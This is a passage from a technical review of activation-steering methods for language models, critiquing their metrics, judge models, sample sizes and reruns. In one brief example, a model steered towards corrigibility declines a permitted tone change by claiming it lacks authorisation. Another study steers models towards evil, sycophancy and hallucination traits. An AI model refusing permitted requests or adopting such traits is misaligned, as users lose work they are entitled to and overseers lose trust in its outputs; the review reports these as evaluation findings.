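| Same vector at the length of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Activation from the correct prompt, at one layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Three other learned directions of equal length | 0.612 to 0.665 | −0.316 to 0.085, including the random direction |
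| Random direction of equal length | 0.175 | See above |

The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At the natural length, they had almost no effect. This counts against the claim that the vector recreates the activation the model has when it translates, though it doesn't matter to someone who only wants Spanish answers. The result covers only one task and one layer per model.

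The Qwen results also show why a random direction is not enough as a control. The steering vector had three times the effect of the random direction, but three other learned directions, including one for a different task, had a slightly larger effect than the steering vector. In Llama, none of the comparison directions had an effect close to the steering vector's.

One can run this control on a repeated edit by scaling the final displacement down to the natural length, or by shortening the horizon until the displacement reaches that length. If the path bends, the two methods produce different activations, so it makes sense to test both.

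The paper also describes an edit that does change the information the model computes with. The researchers trained models to track a hidden state through a series of moves and to write the state down after each one. They then edited the activation at one written state without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, against about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the result changed accordingly, which would not happen if the edit simply favoured one answer.

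### Win rates and combined scores

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which the edited answer scores higher, with each tie counted as half a win. If the edit wins on 30 prompts, ties on 50 and loses on 20, its win rate is (30 + 25)/100 = 55%. The baseline ties with itself on every prompt, so Zhao and colleagues list its win rate as exactly 50%, with no variation between runs. Comparing two baseline runs with different seeds would give a figure near 50%, but rarely exactly 50%. With 100 prompts and no ties, the standard error is 5 points, so 55% would be weak evidence that the edit helps.

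A win rate doesn't measure how large each win is, and its meaning depends on the opponent. Wu and colleagues calculate theirs against a steering method that adds directions from a sparse autoencoder, so 50% in their results means matching that method rather than the unedited model. If both methods fail on most concepts, the ties also pull the win rate towards 50%.

Jin and colleagues take their combined score for FLAS from AxBench. It is the harmonic mean of an answer's ratings for concept (C), instruction (I) and fluency (F), each from 0 to 2,

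3/(1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

or zero if any rating is zero. One of Jin and colleagues' examples asks how to care for a wooden table, with number formatting as the concept. The edited answer gets (2, 2, 1) and a score of 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. The unedited answer gets (0, 2, 1) and a score of 0.

The unedited model gets a combined score of zero here because it does not mention a concept that the prompt never asked for. It would get zero even with a fluency rating of 2, so the combined score hides how much the edit reduced quality. Suppose an edit raises an answer's concept rating from 0 to 2 but lowers its relevance and fluency ratings from 2 to 1. The combined score still rises from 0 to 1.2. A paper should therefore report the three ratings separately for both models.

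The right baseline is sometimes above zero, because some concepts appear without any steering. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured an average combined score of 0.495 for the unedited Gemma-2-9B on ten AxBench concepts.

The final score also depends on whether the harmonic mean is computed before or after averaging across answers. If one answer gets (2, 2, 2) and another gets (0, 2, 2), their harmonic means are 2 and 0, which average to 1. Averaging each rating across the answers first gives (1, 2, 2), whose harmonic mean is 1.5.

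Zhao and colleagues' truthfulness score has a similar problem. It is the percentage of truthful answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones, which can differ from the percentage that are both. If half the answers are truthful and half are informative, the product is 25%, but the share that are both could be anything from 0 to 50%. Zhao and colleagues also report the two percentages separately, so readers can see whether a model has become more truthful by saying less.

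### Measuring side effects

Researchers usually check general knowledge with multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, which covers 57 school and university subjects. Oozeer and colleagues used the first three questions from each subject, 171 in total, so each answer changes the score by about 0.6 percentage points. With K-Steering, the average accuracy over all combinations of tones matched the unedited model's to three decimal places on both models tested. This could mean that the edits are harmless, or that they barely changed the activations on these questions. Reporting how many answers went from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and how far the activations moved, would help distinguish the two.

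Multiple-choice accuracy is a poor measure of the quality of longer text. Perplexity is another measure, and it is low when a separate language model assigns the text a high probability. If that model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the inverse of their geometric mean. Perplexity can rise because the text has become incoherent, or only because its style is unusual. Text that repeats itself can have a very low perplexity, so Zhao and colleagues also measure diversity as the share of word sequences that are distinct. For example, three of the five two-word sequences in "The cat sat the cat sat" are distinct, so its diversity is 0.6.

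Each measure covers only the damage it was designed to detect. Raj chose editing strengths that preserved scores on MMLU, on a science test and on a test of common sense. Some of these edits still worsened performance on school maths and on predicting ordinary text, which had played no part in the choice.

Yang and colleagues therefore use a wider range of 15 measures. Besides fluency and knowledge, they test maths, language understanding, the ability to follow precise instructions, social bias, truthfulness, and whether the model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. They arrange the scales so that higher is always better, then subtract each edited score from the unedited one on the same prompts. Because bias can go in either direction, they score it as the negative of its absolute value, so a change from −0.2 to 0.1 counts as an improvement of 0.1.

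Side effects also depend on the strength of the edit, and a weak edit can look safe because it does little. For most methods, Yang and colleagues plot side effects against the strength of the behaviour, up to the point where the behaviour is strongest. Comparing two methods' curves at the same level of behaviour is fairer than testing each method at its default strength.

### Measuring probabilities as well as text

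Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, argue that evaluations should use open-ended text, account for the model's probabilities, allow comparisons between behaviours and include an informative baseline. One of their examples shows how a test without open-ended text can mislead. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards corrigibility and asked it to authorise a change to a more formal tone. The model agreed when given two answer options, but without them it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

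An edit can also have an effect that doesn't show in the finished text. In another test, they steered the model towards short-term thinking and asked whether it wanted a car now or a better one in a year. The model chose to wait, but the edit had raised the probability of "immediate" to 0.39 at the decisive point, equal to that of "latter". Without the edit, "immediate" was not among the ten most likely words. With another random seed, the edited model could have given the opposite answer.

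Pres and colleagues tested each behaviour with 50 open-ended prompts from earlier work and pairs of continuations from GPT-4, one showing the behaviour and the other opposing it. They compared each continuation's probability before and after the edit, giving most weight to cases where the unedited model did not already favour the behaviour. Comparing both continuations distinguishes promoting a behaviour from suppressing its opposite. Their corrigibility vector made some opposing answers less likely but did not make corrigible ones more likely. They concluded that some edits work less well than earlier reports suggested.

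Later work took up parts of this criticism. Wu and colleagues cite it as a reason to test many concepts on long, open-ended answers, and Oozeer and colleagues cite it as a reason to measure activations as well as text. Raj chooses settings by the probabilities of two fixed answers, but then checks three of the behaviours in free text.

Xu and colleagues use a similar pair of answers to separate preference, the tendency towards a concept, from utility, the ability to produce a valid answer at all. For a restaurant review, one answer might be positive and the other negative. If their probabilities are P₊ and P₋, then

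preference = log(P₊/P₋)

utility = log((P₊ + P₋)/(1 − P₊ − P₋)).

Suppose the unedited model gives the positive review a probability of 0.02 and the negative one 0.06, and an edit changes these to 0.03 and 0.01. Preference rises from −1.10 to 1.10, while utility falls from −2.44 to −3.18. The edit has reversed the preference, but it has also halved the probability that the model writes one of the two reviews, from 0.08 to 0.04. Xu and colleagues tested a range of edit strengths and found that utility was highest near zero strength and fell as the strength moved away from zero in either direction.

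The separation depends on the assumption that both answers are equally good apart from the concept. The utility measure also counts only two particular texts, so it falls if an edit leads the model to write an equally good review in different words. The measure is therefore best used alongside ratings of the text the model actually writes.

### How reliable the judges are

Most of these ratings come from language models, whose errors can affect the whole comparison. Oozeer and colleagues trained a classifier on final-layer activations to decide whether K-Steering or a difference-of-means vector produced more of the wanted behaviour. To check the classifier, they had a language model judge 100 texts for each method in 15 cases, and it agreed with the classifier in 10. They agreed in four of the five cases with one target behaviour and four of the five with two, but only two of the five with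 three.

Agreement in 10 of 15 cases is weak support for the classifier. Oozeer and colleagues picked the cases in which it showed the largest differences between the methods, so agreement in ordinary cases is probably lower. If both verdicts in each case were coin flips, they would still agree at least 10 times in about 15% of experiments. The classifier also favoured K-Steering in all 15 cases, so a classifier that always favoured K-Steering would have had the same score.

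An activation classifier may also detect the edit itself, even when the answer is no different, if it reads activations while the edit is on. This is because whatever the edit adds to the residual stream may still be there at the final layer. To avoid this, one can run the finished text through the unedited model and classify the activations it produces.

Comparisons with human ratings are more encouraging, but uneven. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), 15 people rated the analogies in edited and unedited answers without knowing which was which. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the judge's, but the correlation was only 0.50 for Llama-3.1-8B, on which the edit had little effect. A judge is therefore less likely to rank models correctly when the differences between them are small. *MetaSteer* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini's agreement with a single human rater on 50 texts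 was about 0.70, where 1 is perfect.

Reliability also depends on what the judge has to rate. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), a judge matched the human consensus on 99% of texts for sentiment and 97% for topic, but on only 73% for fluency, the rating meant to reveal damage from the edit. The human raters saw the judge's label and marked whether they agreed, which may have raised all three figures.

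A judge model may also favour text that resembles its own. GPT-4o-mini wrote the AxBench training answers that show each concept, and Jin and colleagues use the same model as their judge. An edit trained on those answers may produce text that GPT-4o-mini scores as showing a concept but that people might not recognise as such. A different model or human raters could score a sample of the answers to test this. The judge should not be told which answer is edited, and side-by-side comparisons should show the answers in random order.

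### How many prompts and concepts

Jin and colleagues test 100 concepts with ten prompts each, which gives 1,000 answers. Answers about the same concept are correlated, because some concepts are easier to include than others. Treating all 1,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.016. Averaging within each concept first gives 0.024, which is the right figure for a claim about concepts in general.

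To check whether 100 concepts are enough, they also ran the edit on 500 and repeatedly drew 100 of these at random. In 95% of the draws, the average was within 0.038 of the average for all 500. That margin is slightly too small for a claim about new concepts, because each draw contains a fifth of the set it is compared with. Without this overlap, the margin would be about 0.043. Neither figure includes the randomness of training, and nor do the confidence intervals for the step counts.

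Adding concepts reduces the standard error more than adding prompts per concept. Doubling the prompts from ten to 20 for each of the 100 concepts would reduce it by about 8%, while doubling the concepts to 200, with ten prompts each, would reduce it by 29% for the same number of answers.

Researchers can also use the paired differences to choose a sample size. In the comparison of two steps with three, the differences had a standard deviation of about 0.17 across concepts. At that level of variation, an experiment needs about 95 concepts for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05, and about 600 for a difference of 0.02. For an edit with a single target behaviour, such as truthfulness, the same calculation applies to prompts instead of concepts.

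## Results against unedited models and other baselines

Repeated edits beat the unedited model in most published comparisons. They beat a well-tuned single edit, or prompting the model for the behaviour, by a smaller margin and sometimes not at all.

### Truthfulness, helpfulness and toxicity

Zhao and colleagues tested ODESteer on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For helpfulness, a reward model compared edited and unedited answers to 500 prompts. For truthfulness, two judge models rated answers to TruthfulQA's 817 questions about common misconceptions. The questions and the score are the same as in the one-step comparison, with the score being the percentage of truthful answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones. For toxicity, the models continued 500 toxic prompts, and an automatic rater scored the continuations from 0 to 1. Arrows in the table go from the unedited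 model's score to the edited model's score.

| Model | Win rate (%) | Truthfulness score | Toxicity | Perplexity | Informative answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 56.3 | 29.0 → 42.2 | 0.257 → 0.188 | 15.98 → 16.33 | 96.0 → 94.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.1 | 39.3 → 59.9 | 0.215 → 0.109 | 18.54 → 21.09 | 94.3 → 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.2 | 45.0 → 63.2 | 0.226 → 0.116 | 19.13 → 20.95 | 97.4 → 94.4 |
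| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.5 | 65.9 → 70.7 | 0.194 → 0.121 | 21.78 → 22.69 | 85.2 → 86.6 |

The edit improved the main measure on every model and task. For example, when asked which books are still banned in France, the unedited Falcon model listed the Bible and the Koran. The edited model answered that neither is banned and that France bans very few books.

Helpfulness and truthfulness improved least on Qwen2.5-7B. The helpfulness win rate of 54.5% on 500 prompts is only about two standard errors above 50%. The truthfulness score started at 65.9, which left less room to improve, but ODESteer closed only 14% of the distance to 100, compared with about a third on Mistral and Llama. Toxicity fell by 38% on Qwen, more than on Falcon.

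These are base models, which have not been further trained to act as assistants. *UniSteer* reports that the unedited instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 85.9 on TruthfulQA. That is 20 points above the base model, whereas ODESteer raised the base model's score by fewer than five, though the prompts and sampling settings differed. Gains on base models may therefore overstate how much an edit would improve the models people actually use.

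The edit raised perplexity by 2% to 14%. This doesn't necessarily mean worse writing, because a polite continuation of a toxic prompt is less predictable. The diversity of the text hardly changed. On three of the models, the share of informative answers fell by one to three points, but the share of truthful answers rose by far more, so evasive answers probably explain little of the gain in truthfulness.

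Zhao and colleagues report improvements of 5.7%, 2.5% and 2.4% for truthfulness, helpfulness and toxicity. These figures match the average lead, in percentage points, over the strongest competing method on each model. Compared with the unedited models, the truthfulness score rose by 14.2 points on average. The 5.7-point lead depends on how well the eight competing methods were tuned. Zhao and colleagues searched for the best strength for two of them and generally kept the published settings for the rest.

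### When other researchers reran ODESteer

Dalili and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same three tasks and four model families to test their own method, COBRAS. In the table, "original" marks the truthfulness scores that Zhao and colleagues published and "rerun" marks the new ones. The difference-of-means method adds a fixed vector once.

| Model | Difference of means, original | ODESteer, original | Difference of means, rerun | ODESteer, rerun | COBRAS, rerun |
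|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 35.0 | 42.2 | 37.9 | 32.1 | 40.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.9 | 59.9 | 63.2 | 65.2 | 66.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 62.5 | 68.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9 | 70.7 | 67.7 | 69.2 | 69.7 |

ODESteer's lead over the fixed vector shrank from 14.0 points to 2.0 on Mistral and from 11.5 to 1.5 on Llama. On Falcon, ODESteer went from leading to trailing by 5.8 points. The remaining leads are about as large as the variation between runs. The leads on Mistral and Llama shrank mostly because the fixed vector did much better the second time.

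A stronger setting for the fixed vector would explain this. In the toxicity test on Falcon, the vector's toxicity score fell from 0.244 in the original to 0.076 in the rerun, while its perplexity rose from 15.9 to 75.6. Those are the usual signs of a much stronger edit. If the rerun did use a stronger setting, much of ODESteer's original advantage came from comparing it with a vector that was too weak.

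The two papers also seem to compute the score differently. In the rerun, 41.7% of the unedited Mistral's answers were truthful and 94.8% were informative. Multiplying these rates gives 39.5, but the listed score is 36.9, which suggests that Dalili and colleagues counted the answers that were both truthful and informative. Using the product for every score would change ODESteer's leads over the fixed vector by less than a point.

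ODESteer's other results were only partly reproduced in the rerun. Its win rates were 49.7% on Falcon, 54.8% on Mistral, 56.3% on Llama and 50.7% on Qwen, so the helpfulness gains on Falcon and Qwen disappeared. Toxicity fell much less on Qwen than it had originally, from 0.194 to 0.170, but the reductions on the other three models were similar to the original ones.

COBRAS had the highest average win rate and truthfulness score on all four models, and the lowest toxicity on three. It cut toxicity by 41% to 54% relative to the unedited models. Its truthfulness lead over ODESteer was clear on Falcon and Llama but within the variation between runs on Mistral and Qwen. On Falcon, a single-step method that rescales and shifts each entry of the activation came within 0.3 points of COBRAS.

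On Mistral, COBRAS raised the share of truthful answers from 41.7% to 85.2% but lowered the share of informative ones from 94.8% to 80.3%. If the combined score counts answers that are both truthful and informative, truthful but uninformative answers rose from about 5% of the total to 19%. That increase would account for roughly a third of the gain in truthful answers, and the same calculation for Llama gives a similar proportion.

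*UniSteer* also reran ODESteer, this time on instruction-tuned models. ODESteer raised the truthfulness score from 64.0 to 72.5 on Llama-3.2-1B, from 54.4 to 63.9 on Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 85.9 to 87.7 on Qwen2.5-7B. UniSteer's own method reached 68.0, 71.4 and 90.8, so ODESteer was better on the smallest model and UniSteer on the other two.

ODESteer did poorly on most of the other tasks in that rerun, but the comparison may be unfair. The paper describes and tunes ODESteer's T as the number of integration steps, but in ODESteer T is the horizon. Searching over step counts at a fixed horizon would hardly change the strength of the edit.

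### Steering towards written concepts

Jin and colleagues compare FLAS mainly with prompting, and report scores on AxBench, where the maximum is 2. They also report scores for HyperSteer, an earlier network that likewise takes a description of the concept as input, but produces a single vector and adds it once. Concepts are "familiar" if they appeared in the training data of FLAS and HyperSteer, and "new" otherwise.

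| Method | Gemma-2-2B, familiar | Gemma-2-2B, new | Gemma-2-9B, familiar | Gemma-2-9B, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained single-step edit | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | – | 0.322 | – |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.151 | – | 0.191 | – |

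On new concepts, FLAS scores higher than prompting by 0.253 on the smaller model and by 0.022 on the larger one. The standard error for FLAS on the smaller model is about 0.024. If the prompting score is equally uncertain and the errors are independent, the difference between the two scores on that model has a standard error of about 0.034. The 0.253 gap is then more than seven standard errors, too large to be chance.

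The second gap is less than one standard error, assuming that scores on the 9B model vary about as much. Two equally good methods would differ by at least 0.022 about half the time. The results therefore don't support Jin and colleagues' claim that FLAS "consistently" outperforms prompting, at least for new concepts on the larger model. The gap for familiar concepts on that model is 0.110, which is probably real.

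These calculations compare scores from different experiments, because Jin and colleagues took the prompting scores from earlier papers. AxBench's list of held-out concepts was unpublished, so Jin and colleagues set aside their own. The choice of concepts alone can shift the average score by more than the gap on the 9B model. When Jin and colleagues divided 500 new concepts into five groups of 100, FLAS's average ranged from 0.994 to 1.023. The limit on answer length also differed, as described earlier.

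Tuning also differed between methods. Most of the other steering methods used the best strength for each concept, chosen on separate prompts, while FLAS used T = 2 for every concept. This puts FLAS at a disadvantage against those methods, but not against prompting, which has no strength to tune. Rerunning the prompting baseline on the same 100 concepts with the same answer length would settle most of these questions.

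The table also leaves out the unedited model, which probably scores close to zero for the reason given earlier. As a rough guide, Jin and colleagues' network scored 0.109 on the smaller model when they trained it without the attention step that reads the concept description. Almost all of FLAS's score therefore depends on the concept description, not on a general effect of the edit.

FLAS's advantage over prompting depends on the amount of training data. On the smaller model, a version trained on about 1,900 concepts scored below prompting, and one trained on about 5,500 scored above it. FLAS reached 0.960 on Qwen3-4B, but Jin and colleagues compare this with the prompting score of Gemma-2-2B, which is weak evidence of whether editing beats prompting on Qwen itself.

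*UniSteer* uses ten AxBench concepts, with ten prompts for each. The method scored 0.36 on Llama-3.2-1B, 0.74 on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.68 on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.00 for each unedited model. LoReFT, a single-step edit trained for each concept, scored 0.42, 0.56 and 0.60 on the same models. With only ten concepts, the 0.08 difference on Qwen2.5-7B could easily be chance. The comparison doesn't include a prompted model, so we can't tell from these scores whether UniSteer beats prompting.

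### Tones, traits and combined requirements

Oozeer and colleagues compared K-Steering with the unedited model by measuring how much it changed the probabilities from a final-layer classifier, which is separate from the classifier that guides the edit. They tested conversational tones on three models and debating styles on two, and the table averages these five combinations. The third method, deep causal transcoding, learns 256 vectors and then matches them to behaviours.

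| Behaviours requested at once | K-Steering | Difference of means | Deep causal transcoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.42 | +0.18 | +0.23 |
| 2 | +0.19 | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| 3 | +0.08 | +0.04 | +0.04 |

Part of the decline occurs because the classifier's probabilities add up to 1, so three wanted behaviours can't average more than one third. K-Steering still has the highest average in each row, but it doesn't lead in every case that makes up the averages. For two tones on Mistral-7B, the difference of means raised the probability by 0.12 and K-Steering by 0.09, although Oozeer and colleagues write that their method does best for all models and numbers of behaviours.

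This experiment used a single gradient step at one layer, so it does not test repeated steps, but it is evidence that the classifier finds a useful direction. A language model that rated the text also scored K-Steering above the difference of means in 10 of the 15 cases described earlier. In a separate experiment that applied both edits once at every layer, the fixed vector did slightly better. It averaged 0.78 over the six pairs of debating styles discussed earlier, compared with 0.75 for K-Steering, and taking several steps did not raise K-Steering's average.

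*UniSteer* measures control over three undesirable traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination). The average trait score, out of 100, rose from 19 to 72 on Llama-3.2-1B, from 4 to 78 on Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 5 to 82 on Qwen2.5-7B. The score covers only answers that a judge rated above 40 out of 100 for coherence, so an edit that ruined half the answers could still score high if the other half showed the trait strongly. The share of discarded answers should therefore be reported with the score. On Qwen2.5-7B, a difference of means scored 81, almost the same as UniSteer.

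The same paper tests instructions with up to five or up to ten requirements, such as including a given phrase. An answer counts only if it meets every requirement that a program can check.

| Model | Up to 5 requirements, unedited → UniSteer (%) | Up to 10 requirements, unedited → UniSteer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12.9 → 14.7 | 5.6 → 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.0 → 12.9 | 5.0 → 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.5 → 21.5 | 10.4 → 13.1 |

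The unedited model is also a prompting baseline here, because the instruction already states the requirements in words, and the edit improved on it only slightly. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 500 prompts, so the largest gain, 2.6 points, would be 13 answers, or about 1.3 standard errors. On Qwen2.5-7B with up to five requirements, most guidance settings did no better than the unedited model. The paper suggests that editing can disturb a model that already follows its instructions.

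### General knowledge and other abilities

Zhao and colleagues fitted ODESteer to truthfulness data on Llama-3.1-8B and then ran three multiple-choice tests. Editing activations with it changed accuracy from 68.0% to 68.3% on a test of common sense, from 74.7% to 74.5% on school science and from 61.8% to 60.9% on MMLU. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions. If they used all of them, the edited model answered over a hundred fewer correctly, which is unlikely to be chance.

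K-Steering did not appear to lower accuracy on MMLU. On the 171 questions that Oozeer and colleagues used, the average accuracy over all combinations of one, two or three tones was 0.579 for OLMo-2-7B and 0.573 for Llama-3.2-3B, the same as for the unedited models.

An exact match on both models is less likely than it may seem. An accuracy of 0.579 means 99 correct answers out of 171. The six single tones give 1,026 answers, and their average accuracy rounds to 0.579 only if exactly 594 are correct. The same reasoning applies to Llama, so on both models the edits must have corrected exactly as many answers as they spoiled. If the edits had changed 50 of the 1,026 answers on each model, and each change were equally likely to help or harm, the changes would balance exactly about 11% of the time on a given model and about 1% of the time on both.

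The simplest explanation is that K-Steering's edits changed few or no answers. They may have been too weak to matter on these questions, which would be a good result, or the program may not have applied them during this test. The difference of means lowered Llama's accuracy to between 0.528 and 0.555, so the test can detect some edits, but this doesn't show that the K-Steering code ran.

An easy way to check whether an edit took effect is to compare the probabilities of the answer letters with the unedited model's. Even a harmless edit should change them slightly, so if they match to the last digit, the edit was not active or was lost to rounding. If the probabilities differ but the answers stay the same, the evidence that the edit is harmless is much stronger.

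With COBRAS, scores on MMLU stayed the same because the edit was almost entirely switched off. Dalili and colleagues fitted COBRAS to truthfulness data and used its gate, which weakens the edit on unfamiliar prompts. At the 70% setting, the gate let through an average of 0.0% of the edit on MMLU prompts with Llama and less than 0.1% with Mistral. Accuracy was 61.6% for Llama and 58.1% for Mistral, the same as without the edit. This is evidence that the gate can distinguish MMLU prompts from the truthfulness data, but it doesn't show that the edit would be safe on MMLU prompts if applied. The MMLU prompts also had a different format from the truthfulness questions, which probably made them easier to distinguish.

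The gate was less decisive on questions that resemble those in TruthfulQA. The table gives scores for Llama-3.1-8B at different gate settings, where a higher percentage lets more of the edit through. Natural Questions is a set of ordinary factual questions.

| Setting | Truthfulness score | Natural Questions (%) | GSM8K maths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 43.0 | 67.1 | 48.7 |
| Gate at 60% | 62.1 | 66.9 | 49.7 |
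| Gate at 70% | 63.6 | 65.6 | 49.5 |
| Gate at 80% | 65.4 | 62.9 | 48.1 |
| Gate at 90% | 66.3 | 60.3 | 43.6 |

Each gain in truthfulness beyond the first row of gated results came with worse performance on factual questions. COBRAS's best truthfulness score on Llama, 68.1, came from a run without the gate, so the claim that the edit preserves other abilities does not apply to that run.

Dalili and colleagues also tried a simpler gate on four methods, including ODESteer and two single-step edits. It kept accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K close to the unedited level for all four, but lowered their truthfulness scores by 1.8 to 4.5 points. Avoiding side effects therefore does not require repeated edits. With this gate, COBRAS scored 63.6 and the better single-step method, which rotates the activation once, scored 61.7.

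### How far the failures of one-step edits apply

Wu and colleagues found in AxBench that prompting beat every steering method they tested. According to Jin and colleagues' summary of the results, stronger steering put more of the concept into the output but steadily worsened fluency and instruction following.

FLAS is a clear exception on the smaller Gemma model. It applies its edit repeatedly, but it also takes the concept description as input and is trained on thousands of concepts. Its one-step version still beat prompting on new concepts, with a score of 0.837. HyperSteer, which applies its vector once, roughly matched prompting on familiar concepts. Part of the improvement therefore comes from better training rather than from taking several steps.

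AxBench's criticism remains largely unaddressed for the other repeated edits. The published comparisons for ODESteer, K-Steering and COBRAS include unedited models and other edits, but not a model prompted to be truthful, polite or expert, so a short instruction might work as well.

Results also vary by model. Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. One method contrasts the predictions of later and earlier layers, and the other two insert vectors taken from worked examples. Many models did not improve, and some got worse.

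None of those methods recomputes its direction from the edited activation, so the study doesn't directly test repeated edits. But the effect of repeated edits also varies widely between models. In the rerun by Dalili and colleagues, ODESteer raised the truthfulness score by 28 points on Mistral and by 3 on Falcon. With results from only four models, researchers can't tell which gain is typical.

The third study, *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025), used steering vectors to change the topic, sentiment, toxicity or reading level of news summaries. The vectors controlled these properties well but damaged the text at high strengths. Prompting gave weaker control but preserved quality. Combining a prompt with a moderate edit gave the best balance between control and quality.

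The damage at high strength almost certainly also occurs with repeated edits, since both FLAS and ODESteer produce worse text at long horizons. Whether repetition improves the trade-off between control and text quality is less clear. Testing this would require comparing the text quality of a repeated edit, a fixed vector, a prompt, and a prompt combined with an edit, all at the same level of control. UniSteer's test with multiple requirements comes closest to testing the combination, and the edit added at most 2.6 points in that test.

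### What a changed output shows about the model's computation

An edited model may give more truthful answers because it uses facts better, or only because it gives a certain kind of answer more often. Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so an edit that only made the model more likely to deny things would score well. One control would be to add questions that sound like misconceptions but whose true answer is yes, such as "Did humans and mammoths live at the same time?"

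In the COBRAS experiments on Llama, the truthfulness edit lowered accuracy on ordinary factual questions when the gate let most of the edit through. Accuracy fell from 67.1% to 60.3% on Natural Questions and from 87.0% to 84.5% on TriviaQA. If the edit had helped the model use facts from its training, these scores might have risen. It seems to have improved the model's ability to answer TruthfulQA more than its use of facts in general. The effect may still be useful, since avoiding common misconceptions is part of being truthful.

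The June 2026 study *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* gives a more general reason for caution. Its steering vectors worked only when they were many times larger than the natural change, so they probably did not recreate the activation that the model itself forms.

Those experiments used fixed vectors, and the published results for the five methods here include no test at the natural scale. Repeating the edit in shorter steps could help, because the path can stay closer to ordinary activations, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this. FLAS's training rewards any displacement that makes the desired answer likely, and ODESteer follows a learned score even if it leads away from ordinary activations.

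Keeping the activation's length fixed, as COBRAS does, is not enough either. Dalili and colleagues used a horizon of 0.65 for Llama in the gate experiment. With that horizon, an activation perpendicular to the axis between undesired and desired examples turns by up to 29 degrees when the gate is fully open, which moves it by about half its length. To tell whether this is large compared with a natural change, one would have to measure how far apart activations for true and false answers normally lie.

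*UniSteer* reports that when the instruction required an answer to start in a particular way, the edits to the first tokens pointed more strongly along the difference-of-means direction for that requirement than the edits to later tokens did. This shows that the learned edit acts where the requirement applies, but not that the unedited model uses the same direction to plan how its answers begin.

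If a repeated edit passed the June 2026 study's hidden-state test, in which the model applied its next move to the edited state, that would be much better evidence about the model's own computation than a higher benchmark score. The curved paths that FLAS learns don't provide comparable evidence, because a network can find a path that works even if the model never follows it on its own.

### Model sizes and tasks not yet tested

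The largest model in the main comparisons of these five methods is Gemma-2-9B, and several results come from models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. FLAS's lead over prompting is smaller on the 9B model than on the 2B model, which is a reason not to extrapolate to larger models. Larger models tend to follow written instructions better, which makes prompting harder to beat. But the smaller lead could also be specific to Gemma 2, since the comparison covers only two sizes of that one model family.

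The answers were short. Jin and colleagues limited them to 256 tokens, and *UniSteer* limited them to 256 or 512 depending on the task. Over several thousand tokens, small errors may build up, or the edit may interfere with something the model wrote much earlier. *UniSteer* lists long texts, multi-turn conversations, planning and multi-step mathematics among the things still to be tested. The GSM8K results for COBRAS are only a partial test of multi-step mathematics, because the gate removed most of the edit on those problems.

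None of the five evaluations covers agents that use tools over many steps. An agent's inputs include the results of its earlier actions, so an edit that slightly changes one decision can alter every later input. Testing single answers would not detect this, even if it measured the change in each answer accurately.
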